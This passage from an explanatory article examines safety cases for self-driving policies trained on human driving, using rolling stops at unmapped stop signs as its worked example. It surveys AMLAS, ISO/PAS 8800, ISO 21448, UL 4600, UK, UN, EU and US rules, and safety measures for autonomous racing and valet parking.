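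By the rule of three, the reviewers' check implies that rolling stops make up at most about 0.1% of the kept examples, or five recordings. The test puts the violation rate at no more than 1 in 10,000 approaches with 95% confidence, so the safety case is complete on paper.

Its weakest part is the map. The screen, the filter, the test and the log all rely on stop-line locations, which the company has probably taken from one source. Suppose the map omits signs that account for 2% of approaches. The screen then misses 20,000 recorded approaches, about 19,900 of them rolling stops, and these stay in the data. The screen also keeps about 4,900 full stops at mapped signs, so rolling stops outnumber full stops by four to one in data that the company believes to be clean. The reviewers don't notice because they only watch approaches to mapped signs.

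At mapped junctions, the filter makes the shuttle stop, which hides its habit of rolling through stop signs. At unmapped junctions, the filter has no stop line to enforce, the tests don't cover the junction, and the log records nothing. If the shuttle rolls through every unmapped sign, it fails to stop on 1 in 50 approaches overall, which is 200 times the claimed limit, but no row of the table shows a problem.

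The company could have people drive every street and list the signs without consulting the map, then choose test junctions from that list. Reviewers could watch random stretches of the raw recordings instead of samples the screen has already selected. Separate sources also matter when estimating how often the policy and the filter fail together. If the policy fails to stop on 1% of approaches and the filter misses 1%, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are unrelated. If both miss the same overgrown signs, it could be 1 in 100.

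Much of the testing would probably happen in simulation, so the company would have to show that the simulated brakes and camera views are realistic enough. ISO, the international standards body, published a standard for this in November 2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

For a hazard that depends on judgement, such as edging too far into a blind junction, the data requirement would more likely be the weakest part.

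### What the standards require of demonstrations

AMLAS, developed at York, is a procedure for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. At the data stage, the developer writes requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then justifies the claim that the data meet them.

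Accuracy is clearly defined for a pedestrian detector, because a reviewer can compare each label with the image. In behaviour cloning, the label is whatever the driver did, so a correctly logged rolling stop counts as accurate even though it is unsafe. Similarly, a dataset can be complete, covering every junction in town, and still teach the car not to stop fully at any of them. A developer can exclude such driving with a requirement under the relevance heading, but has to think of including one.

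*ISO/PAS 8800* is newer and specific to road vehicles. Its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unwanted vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs of an AI system, among other causes. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has a separate clause on data. The published examples of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 offer limited help to developers whose systems copy human driving. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an object detector, which does not learn from a demonstrator. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) follows a dataset through collection, annotation, curation and maintenance, and analyses the hazards that its gaps could cause. Unsafe demonstrations would fit into that analysis, but the paper's main example is also perception.

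ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A policy that rolls through stop signs because its demonstrators did is one example, since the sensors, computer and network all work as built. Under the standard, developers look for conditions in which the intended function is unsafe, including conditions nobody has yet identified, and reduce the risk from them. They can therefore catch a fault learned from demonstrators by observing the car's behaviour, even if nobody traces it to the data.

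The wording of UL 4600, now in its third edition, probably comes closest to covering bad demonstrators. Its scope, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data" and lists training data among the examples. Recordings in which nearly everyone rolls through stop signs are accurate and possibly complete, but they are biased towards breaking the law. UL explains that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so the shuttle company would have to choose its limit of 1 in 10,000 itself and defend the choice.

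### The careful driver and the average driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. British courts already judge people's driving against the same standard.

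The scheme is not yet in operation, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. Consultation on a draft ran from June to 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027. Once the scheme starts, a single traffic infraction by an authorised vehicle will give ministers grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A company could therefore lose its permission to operate because its vehicle copied a rolling stop, even if nobody was nearby.

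The Department for Transport's draft *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats the careful and competent driver as safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted and skilled people who don't always take care. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while other drivers have 11. The average is then two crashes per million miles, so a driving policy that copied the whole population perfectly would crash twice as often as a careful driver.

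Removing impaired and distracted drivers from the recordings would fix this example, but it wouldn't fix rolling stops. If only one in 200 approaches to a stop sign ends in a full stop, most sober and attentive drivers must be rolling through too. The careful driver is partly an ideal, and a developer cannot always find one in a dataset. For habits that nearly everyone shares, screening individual acts makes more sense than screening drivers.

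The draft addresses this problem more directly than the technical standards do. Its tenth principle is that data derived from human drivers should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. But the principle is about judging whether a vehicle travels safely, so read literally it covers the drivers used for comparison and may not cover those used for training. A company could train a policy on careless driving and still pass the comparison if later training or a filter corrected how the vehicle drives.

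The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because it expects early fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results. Death rates are impractical to test for the same reason. Assessors will instead look at behaviour, including hazard anticipation and obedience to traffic rules. This is arguably better for faults copied from demonstrations, since an assessor can see a rolling stop on the first drive, while its effect on crash statistics might take years to appear. Assessing behaviour is less suited to faults that show only in rare conditions, such as close following.

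Some respondents to the government's consultations thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it.

### United Nations, European and American rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). There are two because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. Under both, the manufacturer needs a safety case, an audited safety management system and proof that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must come from simulation,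 track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026).

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation did not set a single pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance proposed by the United Kingdom, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the careful-driver concept. They could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. A reference driver is a model with, for example, a one-second reaction time and a fixed braking force. It helps in judging whether the car could have avoided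 a vehicle that cut in, but is little use for checking whether the car stopped at a stop sign.

The UN texts also rule out systems that depend on changing themselves while they drive. A manufacturer can still collect corrections from its fleet and retrain the system, as in DAgger. However, a UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the retrained system as a new version that must be validated again. For the shuttle company, that could mean another 30,000 approaches after every update.

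The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives, including those that local drivers ignore. They also require it to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists who are hidden from view. This second requirement is relevant to policies copied from privileged demonstrators, as in the example of the parked van.

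The regulation uses two human benchmarks. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service, which suggests a benchmark of ordinary drivers. But when manufacturers set their acceptance criteria, they must take account of any available data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles. A car that is safer than an ordinary driver but less safe than a competent and careful one could therefore avoid posing unreasonable risk, as defined, and still fail well-chosen criteria.

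The records that the regulation requires would not show a rolling stop that the car had copied from demonstrations. The events the car must log include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and lane changes that precede an incident, but not crossing a stop line. A manufacturer that wants to monitor this hazard has to record it voluntarily.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and there is no federal driving test for the software. NHTSA acts mostly after vehicles are on the road, through defect investigations and recalls like those involving Tesla. In January, NHTSA sought views on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The United States belongs to the treaty under which the regulation was drafted, but the regulation would need a separate domestic process to become binding. A member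 that decides not to adopt it only has to explain why in writing.

### Why a racetrack needs weaker evidence

Racing organisers rely more on controlling the track than on proving that the policy is safe. The standard F1TENTH software lets a self-driving car move only while a person holds down a button on a controller. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge's two-car contests, the leading car holds a set speed while the other overtakes, and the organisers raise the speed each round. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League used qualifying times to pick four of eight teams for its first final in April 2024.

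When nobody is in the car or within its reach, the organiser only has to show that a crash won't injure anyone, not that the car won't crash. The evidence is barriers, an empty track and a way to stop the cars remotely. None of it depends on the training data, so a policy that copied a reckless demonstrator may wreck an expensive car but should not hurt anyone. Fifty clean laps could be ample evidence for a solo run on such a track, though they would be weak evidence for a public road.

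A remote stop cannot replace keeping people away. At 70 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 15 metres per second squared, a car needs about 198 metres to stop. It could hit a wall or a marshal before it had slowed much. A second car also weakens the argument slightly, because a crash may then damage another team's car.

Automated valet parking is an intermediate case between the track and the open road. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits it to 30 km/h. At that speed, a car with the same half-second delay and ordinary braking of 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres. It is the first use for which the European Commission chose to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The rules on collisions are strict because car parks contain pedestrians. The car must avoid hitting anyone or anything that crosses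 its path, cuts in or stands in its way, and the tests include stopping or giving way at a junction.
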